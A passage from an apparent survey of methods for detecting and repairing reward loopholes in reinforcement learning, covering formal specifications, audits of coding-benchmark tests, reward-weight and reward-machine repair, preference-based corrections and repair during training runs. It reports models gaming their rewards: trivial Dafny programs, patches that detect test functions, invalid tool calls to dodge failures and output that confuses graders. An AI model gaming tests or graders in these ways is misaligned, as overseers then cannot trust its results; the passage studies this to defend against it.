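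Bozkurt and colleagues also avoid the expected robustness value, because maximising it can favour a policy that usually violates the formula. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula by a margin of 0.1, while another satisfies it by 1.5 in a fifth of its runs and violates it by 0.1 in the rest. Their average robustness values are 0.1 and 0.22, so training would favour the second policy, even though it violates the formula in four out of five runs. Averaging during training can therefore turn a sound check into a reward with a loophole.

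A formula can also be correct but too coarse for an agent to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) describes a method that narrows a formula when training on it fails. In a maze of nine rooms, the target region included a room where the agent got stuck. Removing that room raised the success rate from 15 to 85 percent. In randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, refinement raised the success rate from about 20 to about 60 percent. Every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original, so refinement cannot admit behaviour that the original forbade, but it may well keep an existing loophole. The method also needs some successful runs. One training algorithm spread its exploration too thinly to produce any, so refinement was impossible.

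Together, these studies weaken the reply that checks are too sparse to learn from, because agents can learn from a formula when they have suitable memory and some intermediate guidance.

The time each judgement takes is a better reason when the oracle is a person. One training run in the Dafny study below called an automatic checker about 200,000 times. If each call were a ten-minute human review, the reviews would take about 33,000 hours, or 16 working years. The same reviewer could judge a few hundred behaviours from a search in a couple of weeks. Comparisons also supply no reward for a single attempt, so the designer has to fit a reward function to them. That function is a proxy with its own loopholes, as in the tomato plant example.

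The strongest reply, though, is that most checks cover only part of the objective. An agent trained on a partial check can learn to exploit what the check misses, as it can with any other incomplete reward, and the designer then needs a different oracle to find out what went wrong.

### A formal specification with loopholes

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), comes about as close as anyone has to training on a perfect check. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write code in Dafny, a programming language in which each program includes a specification of the conditions its inputs and result must meet. A checker tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, so there are no untested inputs to exploit. Tan rewarded the model mainly for passing the checker. The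 average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum, though some of it was partial credit for code that compiled without a proof.

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks. One task, about packing cowbells, required only a non-negative result, and the model's program returned 0 every time. This program had a valid proof but was useless. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model simply called it.

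The farm program gives the right answer for every input, so someone who wants working code should accept it. It is a loophole only if the objective is to teach the model to work out the algorithm. The cowbell program is unacceptable under either objective. An oracle needs to know which objective applies, and it cannot get this from the specification.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from weak specifications. For the next run, Tan had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the original problem and how much of the solution they gave away, and kept 1,149. On these, the held-out reward rose from 0.3 percent to a peak of 24.7 percent, then fell to 9.7 percent by the end of training. The filter also removed trivial tasks, so the lower figure does not measure hacking alone.

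### Rajan's audit of coding environments

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tests these oracles against one another in the most detail. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Astropy and Django. For each task, a language model acting as an attacker received the bug report, the tests that a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the developers' reference fix. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

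Passing the tests does not make a patch an exploit, since it may be a correct fix. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the reference in two steps:

1. Compare the changed lines, ignoring spaces, comments and other trivial differences. If they match the reference, the patch is a correct fix.
2. Otherwise, run the patch and the reference on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by a language model. Run the reference twice and discard any input on which its own results differ. The patch counts as an exploit if its results differ from the reference on any remaining input.

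With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed the tests, on 14 tasks. Five of them matched the reference fix in all but trivial details, and two more behaved identically to it. The rest were exploits, on 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. One exploit checked whether particular test functions were running and behaved differently inside them. Another returned the fixed text "memoryview" for any input of that type. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 it averaged 57.8 percent over three runs.

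A difference on some input can be harmless, so Rajan also did a stricter count that included only differences on inputs the bug report mentions. By that count, the rates were 8.2 percent for the first attacker and 21.8 percent for the second.

The comparison with the reference mattered most when the attacker did not see the developers' fix. In three such runs with Sonnet 5.5, 28 of 91 passing "exploits" (31 percent) were actually the correct fix. When the attacker had seen the fix and was supposed to avoid it, the share was 4 percent. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one, though the model may also have reproduced the fix from its training data. Without this comparison, a loop would have added correct fixes to its regression set as counterexamples.

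Indirect evidence could not replace the comparison. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty, but Rajan found that most of this gap arose because the exploitable tasks were easier to pass in general.

For the repairs, a language model wrote new tests intended to reject the exploits. Running each new test on both the reference and the exploit settles whether it works:

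| Reference | Exploit | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Closes this loophole |
| Passes | Passes | Leaves it open |
| Fails | Passes or fails | Rejects correct work |

Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of the behaviour described in the function's documentation. If included in the reward, each of these failing tests would have penalised the correct fix.

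Rajan also used a language model to judge which tests blocked their exploits. Across four versions of the repair process, 61 of the model's positive verdicts could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. Three versions first discarded tests that failed on the reference, but 16 of the 42 checkable verdicts (38 percent) were still wrong because the tests passed on both the reference and the exploit. In the version without this filter, the model judged 7 of 8 exploitable tasks to be repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

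Rajan reports that execution can also fail. One script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, silently dropped the rest and ran the tests. In another case, the repair process read its exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of 20 targets were not the exploits Rajan had verified. Execution left 31 of the judge's 92 positive verdicts undecided, mostly because a test could not run or a patch did not apply. These undecided cases belong in a separate category, because counting an error as a pass or a failure would distort the result.

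With the checks in place, the process produces usable repairs. Rajan later confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the public data used to train a coding agent. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix.

### Where execution cannot decide

Even with a reference, someone has to decide which differences from it matter. Rajan ran 873 patches from the same training data, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 61 percent behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4 percent did so on an input that the bug report describes. A language model reviewed these 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which had not seen those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. Going by the models' judgments, between 6.4 and 10.5 percent of the 873 fixes are wrong, but no person labelled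 these cases. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

In this arrangement, the judge can dismiss a difference found by execution but cannot add one, so its errors cannot turn a patch that behaves like the reference into a counterexample. This protection depends on having a reference.

Rajan damaged correct outputs from scientific tasks in known ways and ran them through the tasks' graders. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted clearly wrong outputs, although an agent that spent up to an hour per task looking for exploits had found none in 61 tasks. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it gave full reward when every location in the table was missing. Most of these tests need a correct output to start from, but a designer who doesn't know the right answer can still test a grader with an empty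 file or a column of missing values, since these are recognisably wrong.

People or models have to judge everything else, and the evidence they see matters. *BenchShield* based its final labels on the transcript, the grader's source code, the record of the outcome and the environment's configuration. With that evidence, a reviewer can check whether a suspicious action could have affected the reward. If reviewers still disagree, it is safer to record the behaviour as undecided and keep it out of the regression set. This may leave a loophole open for now, but a later search can find it again, whereas a false alarm would stay in the set.

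## Changing the reward so that the counterexample no longer pays

The smallest repair to a reward function changes only its numbers. When no choice of numbers works, the designer has to change the function's structure, by making the reward depend on earlier steps or by adding a correction learned from data.

### Adjusting the weights

Many reward functions are weighted sums of features, such as the time a task takes or the number of collisions. Let μ be a run's discounted total for each feature and w the list of weights, so that the return is w · μ. Suppose an exploit has totals μ_bad, and a known good behaviour in the same configuration has totals μ_good. The exploit stops paying when

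w · (μ_good − μ_bad) ≥ ε.

Each counterexample adds one inequality of this kind. Linear programming can then quickly find weights that satisfy all of them, or show that none exist. (It is enough for one acceptable behaviour to beat the exploit, so naming a particular one can be stricter than necessary. Leaving the choice open makes the problem much harder, because the permitted weights no longer form a convex set.)

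For example, a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It gets 10 for a delivery and loses a for every minute and b for every time it bumps into someone. The designer starts with a = b = 1 and wants a margin of 1, and there is no discounting. Three configurations matter:

| Configuration | Acceptable behaviour | Unwanted behaviour | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor | Waits for gaps: 6 minutes, no bumps | Pushes through: 3 minutes, 2 bumps | 2b − 3a ≥ 1 |
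| Packed lobby | Delivers in 8 minutes with 1 unavoidable bump | Parks at once and delivers nothing | 10 − 8a − b ≥ 1 |
| Empty corridor | Goes straight there: 2 minutes | Wanders about first: 7 minutes | 5a ≥ 1 |

With the original weights, pushing through the busy corridor returns 5 and waiting returns 4, so the search finds a counterexample there. Doubling the penalty for bumps satisfies the first inequality, but a delivery in the packed lobby then returns 0, the same as parking, so the robot gains nothing by setting off.

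All three inequalities hold if a is between 0.2 and about 0.89 and b is between 0.5 + 1.5a and 9 − 8a. The permitted weights closest to the originals in straight-line distance are a ≈ 0.54 and b ≈ 1.31, but they leave little margin. In a longer corridor where pushing through saves five minutes instead of three, it would again score higher than waiting, by 0.08. With a = 0.3 and b = 3, which are further inside the permitted region, waiting remains better by at least 1 until pushing through saves more than 16 minutes. A repair should therefore probably aim for a wide margin, even if that means changing the weights more.

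Sometimes no weights satisfy all the inequalities, as with the checkpoint reward on the race track. The designer can then conclude that the features themselves are inadequate.

### Counterexamples from a model checker

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) introduced an early method that uses counterexamples to learn reward weights. In apprenticeship learning, an expert demonstrates the task, so nobody has to write a reward. The standard algorithm looks for reward weights under which the expert's return exceeds that of every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on these weights, adds it to the list of policies, and repeats.

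Demonstrations usually show only successes, so the learner may not find out what to avoid. Zhou and Li illustrate this with a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, where a move goes in a random direction 20 percent of the time. They supplied 10,000 demonstrations that reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learned reward was similar for unsafe cells and their neighbours, and the resulting policy had an 82.6 percent probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6 percent for the policy that produced the demonstrations.

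Their remedy needs a written limit, for example that the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 20 percent. A single run cannot violate such a limit, so a counterexample is a set of unsafe runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current weights. A model checker, which analyses a mathematical model of the task, calculates the policy's probability of becoming unsafe.
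2. If the probability is too high, find a small set of runs that shows this and calculate their feature totals, μ_cex.
3. Choose new weights w, of length at most 1, to make the smallest value of the following expression as large as possible:

k w · (μ_expert − μ_π) + (1 − k) w · (μ_π′ − μ_cex).

Here π and π′ range over the safe policies found so far. The k term favours weights that give the expert a higher reward than these policies, and the other term favours weights that give these policies a higher reward than the counterexamples. At k = 1, the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning. When it finds an unsafe policy, it moves k towards a lower bound, which emphasises safety more. When it finds a safe policy, it raises the lower bound to the current k and resets k to 1. The method returns only a policy that has passed the check. It needs one safe policy to start from, and a policy that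 stays in the first cell is enough.

Each policy the method trains is optimal for its reward weights, so an unsafe policy reveals a loophole in the reward. In the grid, the method found a policy that was unsafe in 19.0 percent of runs, within the 20 percent limit, and the new weights gave the unsafe cells low rewards. Zhou and Li also tested the method on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the pole must not lean more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 from the centre on that side. In mountain car, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill while obeying a speed limit near both ends of the track.

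| Task | Permitted probability of an unsafe run | Achieved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (more steps are better) | No limit | 49.1% | 165 |
| | 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| | 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| | 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Mountain car (fewer steps are better) | No limit | 69.2% | 54 |
| | 60% | 43.4% | 57 |
| | 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| | 20% | 4.9% | Did not reach the top in 66 steps |

Moderate limits reduce performance fairly little, but the strictest ones reduce it a lot. In mountain car, the policy for the 20 percent limit no longer did the task at all. The safety formula doesn't require the policy to do the task, and only the demonstrations push the method towards doing it. The safest cart-pole policy, for example, lets the pole fall after about 8 steps.

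For cart-pole and mountain car, Zhou and Li built the mathematical model from sampled data. The model checker will find a counterexample if that model contains one, but the simulator may behave differently from the model. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) extends the method to several agents and keeps the same weighting between imitation and safety.

### Reward programs

A program can reward something only once because it can check what happened earlier in the run, which a weighted sum of per-step features cannot do. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) applies sketching to rewards. The designer writes a program that assigns rewards to events and leaves the amounts as holes.

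In one of their tasks, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward only at the goal. The sketch also assigns rewards or penalties to picking up the key, unlocking the door, dropping the key before using it, and closing the door. These values can easily create a loophole. If the reward for picking up the key exceeds the penalty for dropping it, the agent gains by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. With a reward of 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever gives a return of about 15.2.

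The designer can rule this out with a *symbolic constraint*, a condition that the holes must satisfy. Here the penalty for dropping an unused key must be at least as large as the reward for picking it up. Another constraint makes the goal worth at least as much as any other event. A confirmed counterexample could also lead to a new constraint, although Zhou and Li have the designer think of the constraints in advance.

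Their method uses demonstrations to fill the holes. It trains a policy on the most likely version of the program while a neural network learns to tell the policy's runs from the expert's. It then shifts towards reward amounts that satisfy the constraints and make the two sets of runs harder to tell apart. One demonstration was enough for the key-and-door task. In a maze with blocked and locked rooms, six demonstrations worked about as well as ten, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than six. The amounts learned in small mazes also worked in larger ones.

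Zhou and Li also filled the holes with random amounts that satisfied the constraints. In one maze, agents trained on these rewards needed more experience than agents trained on the environment's own reward, and in the largest maze, their performance tended to fall during training. A reward can therefore still be hard to learn from after the designer has closed every loophole they thought of.

### Reward machines

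In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write the reward as a small automaton with a finite number of states. Events in the environment move the automaton from one state to another, and the reward for an event depends on the current state. In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The automaton changes state when the robot picks up the coffee, gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the office, and ends the run without a reward if the robot steps on a decoration.

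A *labelling function* identifies which events have just occurred and passes them to the machine. The agent also observes the machine's state, which provides the memory that the race-track repairs need.

The repaired race-track reward needs only three states before the finish, because the car cannot reach the second checkpoint before the first:

| State | Passes checkpoint 1 | Passes checkpoint 2 | Crosses the finish |
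|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint yet | Pays 1, go to "One checkpoint" | Cannot happen | Pays 0, end |
| One checkpoint | Pays 0 | Pays 1, go to "Both checkpoints" | Pays 0, end |
| Both checkpoints | Pays 0 | Pays 0 | Pays 10, end |

Each counterexample can be repaired with a visible change to this table. To stop the circling, the designer needs to add states in which a checkpoint that the car has already passed gives no reward. To stop the short cut, the designer changes the reward for the finish in the top two rows from 10 to 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The effects of changing one weight in a sum are much harder to see.

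Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can express any reward that depends on the past through a finite set of regular expressions, which describe patterns in a sequence of events. It cannot keep an unbounded count, so a rule such as "reward each lap less than the one before" would need a new state for each lap. It also depends on the labelling function. If that function marks a checkpoint as reached when the car only came near it, changing the table will not solve the problem.

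Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) write in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that writing a reward machine and its labels by hand is laborious and error-prone. They use a SAT solver to infer both from an expert's policy. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, the machine must be in a different state after each one. Each such pair of histories adds a constraint for the solver.

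Confirmed counterexamples could supply similar constraints. On the race track, one car crosses the finish after driving the whole track and another after taking the short cut. Both histories end with the same event, but the oracle judges them differently, so a correct machine must distinguish between them. The designer would learn from this where the reward needs more memory, but not how much reward to give for each event.

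### Language models that rewrite reward code

Eureka (2023), which wrote the rewards for the button-pressing robot, also produces rewards as programs. According to *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026), the language model refines its code after each round of training, using feedback on performance. This resembles counterexample-guided repair, but Eureka does not search for configurations in which the reward fails.

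The difference would show on the race track. Suppose the feedback is the share of runs that finish, and the car trains on a track of 30 steps. Under the original reward, the car circles and never finishes, so the language model might well change the reward to count each checkpoint only once. The car then takes the short cut and finishes every time, so the feedback is perfect and nothing prompts another change. A loop that stored counterexamples and searched for more would still have to ask an oracle about the short cut.

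A loop of this kind can therefore repair only failures that lower its performance measure. This may be enough if the measure is accurate and the training configurations are varied. The language model then turns a correct but infrequent signal into a reward that an agent can learn from, which human designers find difficult. CARD's check against earlier behaviours is closer to the repair loop, but it covers only behaviours that CARD's own training runs produce.

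Memery and Subr criticise Eureka's rewards as hard to interpret and not modular. In their method, a language model and an evolutionary search write small programs that detect events in a physics simulation, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. The system then translates a goal in ordinary language into a reward program, and an optimiser looks for actions that maximise it. A designer could repair such a reward more easily, because an exploit would point to a particular event or detector, but someone would still have to find the exploit first.

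### Preference-Based Reward Repair

The methods so far need features, events or code that a designer can name. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward as it is and add a learned correction:

r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. The correction g is a neural network that is zero everywhere at the start. If the written reward is mostly right and a few steps account for the exploit, learning g should take less data than learning a whole reward.

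In each round, the method collects k runs from the newly trained policy and k from a fixed *reference policy*, and the oracle judges which run is better in each of the k² pairs. The reference policy can be a simple heuristic or an older controller. It does not need to perform well, because its purpose is to give the oracle something different to compare with the exploit.

**The loss.** The repaired reward should predict the preferences. The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ is

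1 / (1 + e^−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))),

where R is the return under the repaired reward. On the race track at L = 12, driving the whole track returns 10.75 and circling 24.4. Before any correction, the model thus gives a preference for the whole track a probability of about one in a million. The correction has to reverse this difference, but it could do so by raising the return of the whole track or by lowering that of circling. The comparison alone does not determine which.

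Two further terms settle this. Let g(τ) be the total discounted correction over a run. The full loss is

L_pref + λ₁ × mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × mean over D⁻ of g(τ_preferred)²,

where D⁺ contains the pairs that the original reward ranks correctly and D⁻ the pairs that it ranks wrongly.

- L_pref is small when the repaired reward predicts the preferences well.
- The λ₁ term keeps the correction close to zero on both runs of a correctly ranked pair, which protects the parts of the reward that already work.
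- The λ₂ term keeps it close to zero on the better run of a wrongly ranked pair. The cheapest way to fix the ranking is then to lower the reward of the worse run.

In the race-track example, the correction would penalise the steps in which the car turns back towards the checkpoint. This approach suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, as in most known cases of reward hacking. Since a reward can also score behaviour too low, the method weakens both extra terms as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

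**The tasks.** Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with known loopholes:

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic control | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real government measures | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
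| Highway traffic | Pays for average speed | Cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Tomato garden (a grid world) | Pays at a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the plants | 361 |

A program, rather than people, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. At one minute per comparison, a person would still need about 104 hours for a single round of the pandemic task.

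One baseline left the written reward unchanged and penalised the agent for departing from the reference policy. Two others learned a whole reward from preferences, one with this penalty and one without. The last two learned an additive correction, as the proposed method does, but used only the standard preference loss. One of these included the penalty. The other, called residual reward modelling, did not, and it selected pairs of runs whose ranking was most uncertain.

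After two corrections, the new method was well ahead of every baseline in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic, it was level with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline in all four tasks and did better than its own reference policy. It was also steadier in most tasks, whereas several baselines got worse after some rounds of new preferences. This steadiness matters because a designer without access to the true reward could not tell a good round from a bad one. With nine runs per method, the advantage over every baseline was statistically significant in at least one round in each task except traffic.

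Residual reward modelling shows why the reference policy helps. In the tomato garden, its agent went straight to the sprinkler, so all its runs were similar, and the better ones happened to pass a few more plants on the way. The correction raised the reward for those plants. The agent kept to the same corner, so no comparison included the rest of the garden.

In the ablations, removing both extra loss terms made performance lower and much less stable in all four tasks. In the tomato garden, the correction raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learned to copy that policy. Removing only one term hurt performance in two tasks. The pandemic task depended more on λ₁ and the insulin task more on λ₂. Even with the new loss, the other correction methods matched the full method only in the traffic task.

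A randomly initialised reference policy worked nearly as well as the realistic ones, which suggests that a reference policy's quality matters less than whether it behaves differently from the exploit. The quality of the written reward matters more than that of the reference policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the written reward with a random neural network in the tomato garden, the repair did not reach near-optimal performance. Rewards that were too harsh on good behaviour could be repaired, though this took more comparisons in the garden. Slightly noisier preferences made no difference in the garden, but performance fell when a choice that had been right 90 percent of the time was right only 75 percent.

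**Longer training.** A repaired reward should also work for agents that were not used in the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained new policies on the final rewards for the three larger tasks, first for the usual number of steps and then for longer. The new policies were close to optimal after the usual number of steps. With longer training, their performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

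In the insulin task, the correction was based only on exploits from policies with a certain amount of training, and more training presumably led to behaviour that was not among them. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it makes the length of training part of the repair, so anyone who reuses the reward needs to know that length.

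**Stopping short.** The method can also settle for a mediocre policy, as the paper shows with a small example. Suppose there are four options with these values:

| Option | True value | Written reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 |
| B (the reference policy's choice) | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |

The agent first chooses A. The oracle prefers B, so the correction lowers the reward for A to below 3. The agent then chooses C. Both the oracle and the written reward rank C above B, so the reward stops changing. The correction has closed the loophole, and the agent beats the reference policy but never tries D, the best option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove guarantees for idealised versions of the method, one of which adds exploration to avoid this problem, but their experiments used the version without added exploration.

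### Retraining a reward model on its own failures

The reward for a language model often comes from a *reward model*, a neural network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Such a reward has no written part to correct. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find its own failures.

The search generates responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To find a good response with a low reward, it uses a language model trained to give good responses. At each step, the search takes this model's most likely next tokens and picks one that keeps the reward low and the text fluent. To find a bad response with a high reward, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. An agent would exploit a bad response with a high reward as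 a loophole. A good response with a low reward is closer to a false alarm, since the reward penalises something good.

REFORM does this for the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence the model most. It keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other response in the original pair. It then adds the correct ranking to the data and trains a new reward model from scratch.

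The method assumes that the well-trained model writes good responses and the badly trained model writes bad ones, so nobody has to label the new responses. This assumption is a weak oracle, because steering a good model towards low-reward words could produce a response that deserves its low score. Pathmanathan and Huang used another language model to measure how often the responses kept their intended quality, and suggest that people could label the responses for more reliable results.

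They tested the method on two datasets about helpful and harmless responses, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. Another language model reworded the test responses by adding padding, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average, these changes misled the retrained reward models less than the original models, though capitals were an exception. The rewordings did not come from the search that produced the new training data, so the improvement is some evidence that retraining did more than block the recorded failures.

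Accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28 to 62.69 percent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 percent on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs. Language models trained with the new reward models wrote about equally readable responses and scored slightly better for harmlessness. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the method finds every failure, which is unlikely given the number of possible rewordings.

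### Repairs that are too narrow or too broad

A repair can be so narrow that it blocks only the recorded behaviour. Suppose the race-track designer responds to the first counterexample with a large penalty for circling checkpoint 1. The recorded behaviour now scores badly, but at L = 12 the car can pass checkpoint 1 once and then circle checkpoint 2. It still passes a checkpoint at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on, so its return remains 24.4.

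Training a new policy in the stored configuration would catch this case but miss an exploit that returns only in a slightly different configuration, like pushing through the longer corridor in the delivery example. The designer could therefore also vary the counterexample before accepting a repair, for instance by making the track or corridor a little longer and training there too. A repair that removes the reason for the exploit is more likely to pass these tests. For example, rewarding each checkpoint only once works wherever the car circles, because a second pass earns no reward.

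A repair can also be so broad that it forbids legitimate behaviour. A common response to an agent that wastes time is to penalize every step. On the race track at L = 12, with the other rewards at their original values, no step penalty makes driving the whole track the best behaviour. The penalty must exceed about 0.15 to make circling worse than driving the whole track, but above about 0.10 the short cut is already better than the whole track because it takes only two steps.

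A penalty can be too high for learning even if the optimal policy is fine, and checking returns on paper would not reveal this problem. Zhou and Li point out that in the key-and-door task, a large penalty for closing the door could teach a half-trained agent to avoid the door, so it would never discover that it has to go through the door to reach the goal.

The regression set needs entries for each kind of mistake. Counterexamples guard against loopholes that return, but a reward that makes the agent do nothing may pass all of them if the oracle checks only for forbidden behaviour, as the safest cart-pole policy did. The set also needs configurations in which the agent has to act, each with a known good behaviour that must score higher than doing nothing. The packed lobby is one such configuration. It shows no exploit under the original weights, so a designer who stored only exploits would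 have omitted it, doubled the penalty for bumps and left the parcels undelivered.

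## Repairing the reward while the policy is still training

In the race track example, a designer who repairs the reward between complete training runs needs three runs: one to find the circling, one to find the short cut after Repair 1, and one to check that Repair 2 works. For a large language model, each run may take weeks. The designer could instead look for loopholes before training, or change the reward partway through a single run.

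| Time of repair | Loopholes the search can find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Those within reach of the starting policy or a separate attacker | Only search and repair, but loopholes that appear later stay open |
| Between complete runs | Those that a fully trained policy uses | A whole training run for every round |
| During a run | Those that the policy has reached so far | Constant monitoring, a changing reward, and a policy that may keep bad habits |

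*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, describes a typical repair between training runs. An agent learned during training to write output that confused the language-model judge in its grader. The developers added another check to the grader, which prevented the exploit in follow-up experiments. A new run also starts with a policy that hasn't learned the old one's habits.

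Repairing the reward before training takes far fewer resources. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), for example, describes a loop in which one model attacks a grader and another repairs it. But repairing the reward in advance is difficult because training changes what the policy tries.

### Why a search before training misses loopholes

A loophole can grow only if the policy tries it and the grader pays for it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a number they call *exposure*:

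exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that use the loophole × chance that the grader accepts it.

With 256 attempts per step, a trick that appears in 2 percent of them and works 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 3. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems with language-model judges that sometimes accept an empty phrase in place of an answer. In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the trick with the highest exposure spread first. Ranking tricks by the judge's acceptance rate alone picked out the first to spread in only six of those runs.

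A check of the starting policy can therefore predict the first loophole, but it is a poor guide to the next. In three of four runs designed to test the prediction, a second trick later replaced the first, although its initial exposure was lower than that of any trick that had spread in the main runs. In two other runs, the experimenters blocked the trick that had originally won. Exploitation then started 10 or 20 steps later, with a different trick. (Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model these tricks beforehand. Only 19 of its 174,760 original responses contained one, and without the teaching no trick spread within 300 steps.)

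Rare behaviour is not always harmless, because training can make it common. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a one-billion-parameter model earned a hidden reward for using a particular word in a story about an ancient forest. One such word, "Tuesday", appeared in 0.16 percent of the stories before training and in 47.7 percent after 100 steps. A designer who read 100 stories from before training would have had an 85 percent chance of never seeing the word.

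The initial rate of hacking doesn't reliably show how much time there is for a repair. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs of coding models and recorded when hacks reached half of all attempts. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach this point. Runs reached it sooner with more attempts per task or with easy tasks first, but the timing varied even between runs with identical settings.

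The grader's error rate can also change during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak grader was wrong in about 39 percent of the cases where it newly gave credit on medical tasks. By the end of training, that rate had risen by about 25 percentage points for policies of three different sizes. The rate for a stronger grader showed no upward trend.

### Repairs during commercial training runs

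Companies already change rewards during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of reward hacking in its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and hacks and misconfigurations began to outpace repairs. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for various faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

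Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two repairs in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The training system originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. The developers began to count these calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often right, so this repair had to reduce the incentive to ask without forbidding questions.

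Neither company reports a comparison run without the repair, so it is hard to tell how much the repairs helped.

### How Online Environment Repair works

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, by Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026), provides such a comparison. It uses CATCH, a testbed that Shouli Wang and colleagues released in 2026 for studying reward hacking in coding agents. CATCH contains coding problems with deliberate loopholes, along with example solutions that prime a policy to cheat occasionally.

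All CATCH problems share a layout that a single patch could secure. Lu and colleagues therefore turned them into 256 small software repositories in eight families of 32, each family with its own weaknesses. They first trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on 8,000 honest and 3,000 cheating examples. Reinforcement learning then ran for 160 steps, each with 16 attempts at 16 tasks. A step with repair works as follows:

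1. The current graders score every attempt. A suspicious attempt keeps its full reward.
2. Detection programs examine the attempts that passed. They use evidence from the code and its execution, such as changes to protected files or different results in a clean copy of the repository.
3. The policy learns from the scores as usual.
4. For each suspect task, a language model with 32 billion parameters proposes a patch to the grader or its surrounding files. It has up to three tries.
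5. The patch must pass three gates. The task and its scored tests must be intact, the recorded exploit must now fail, and known good solutions must still pass.
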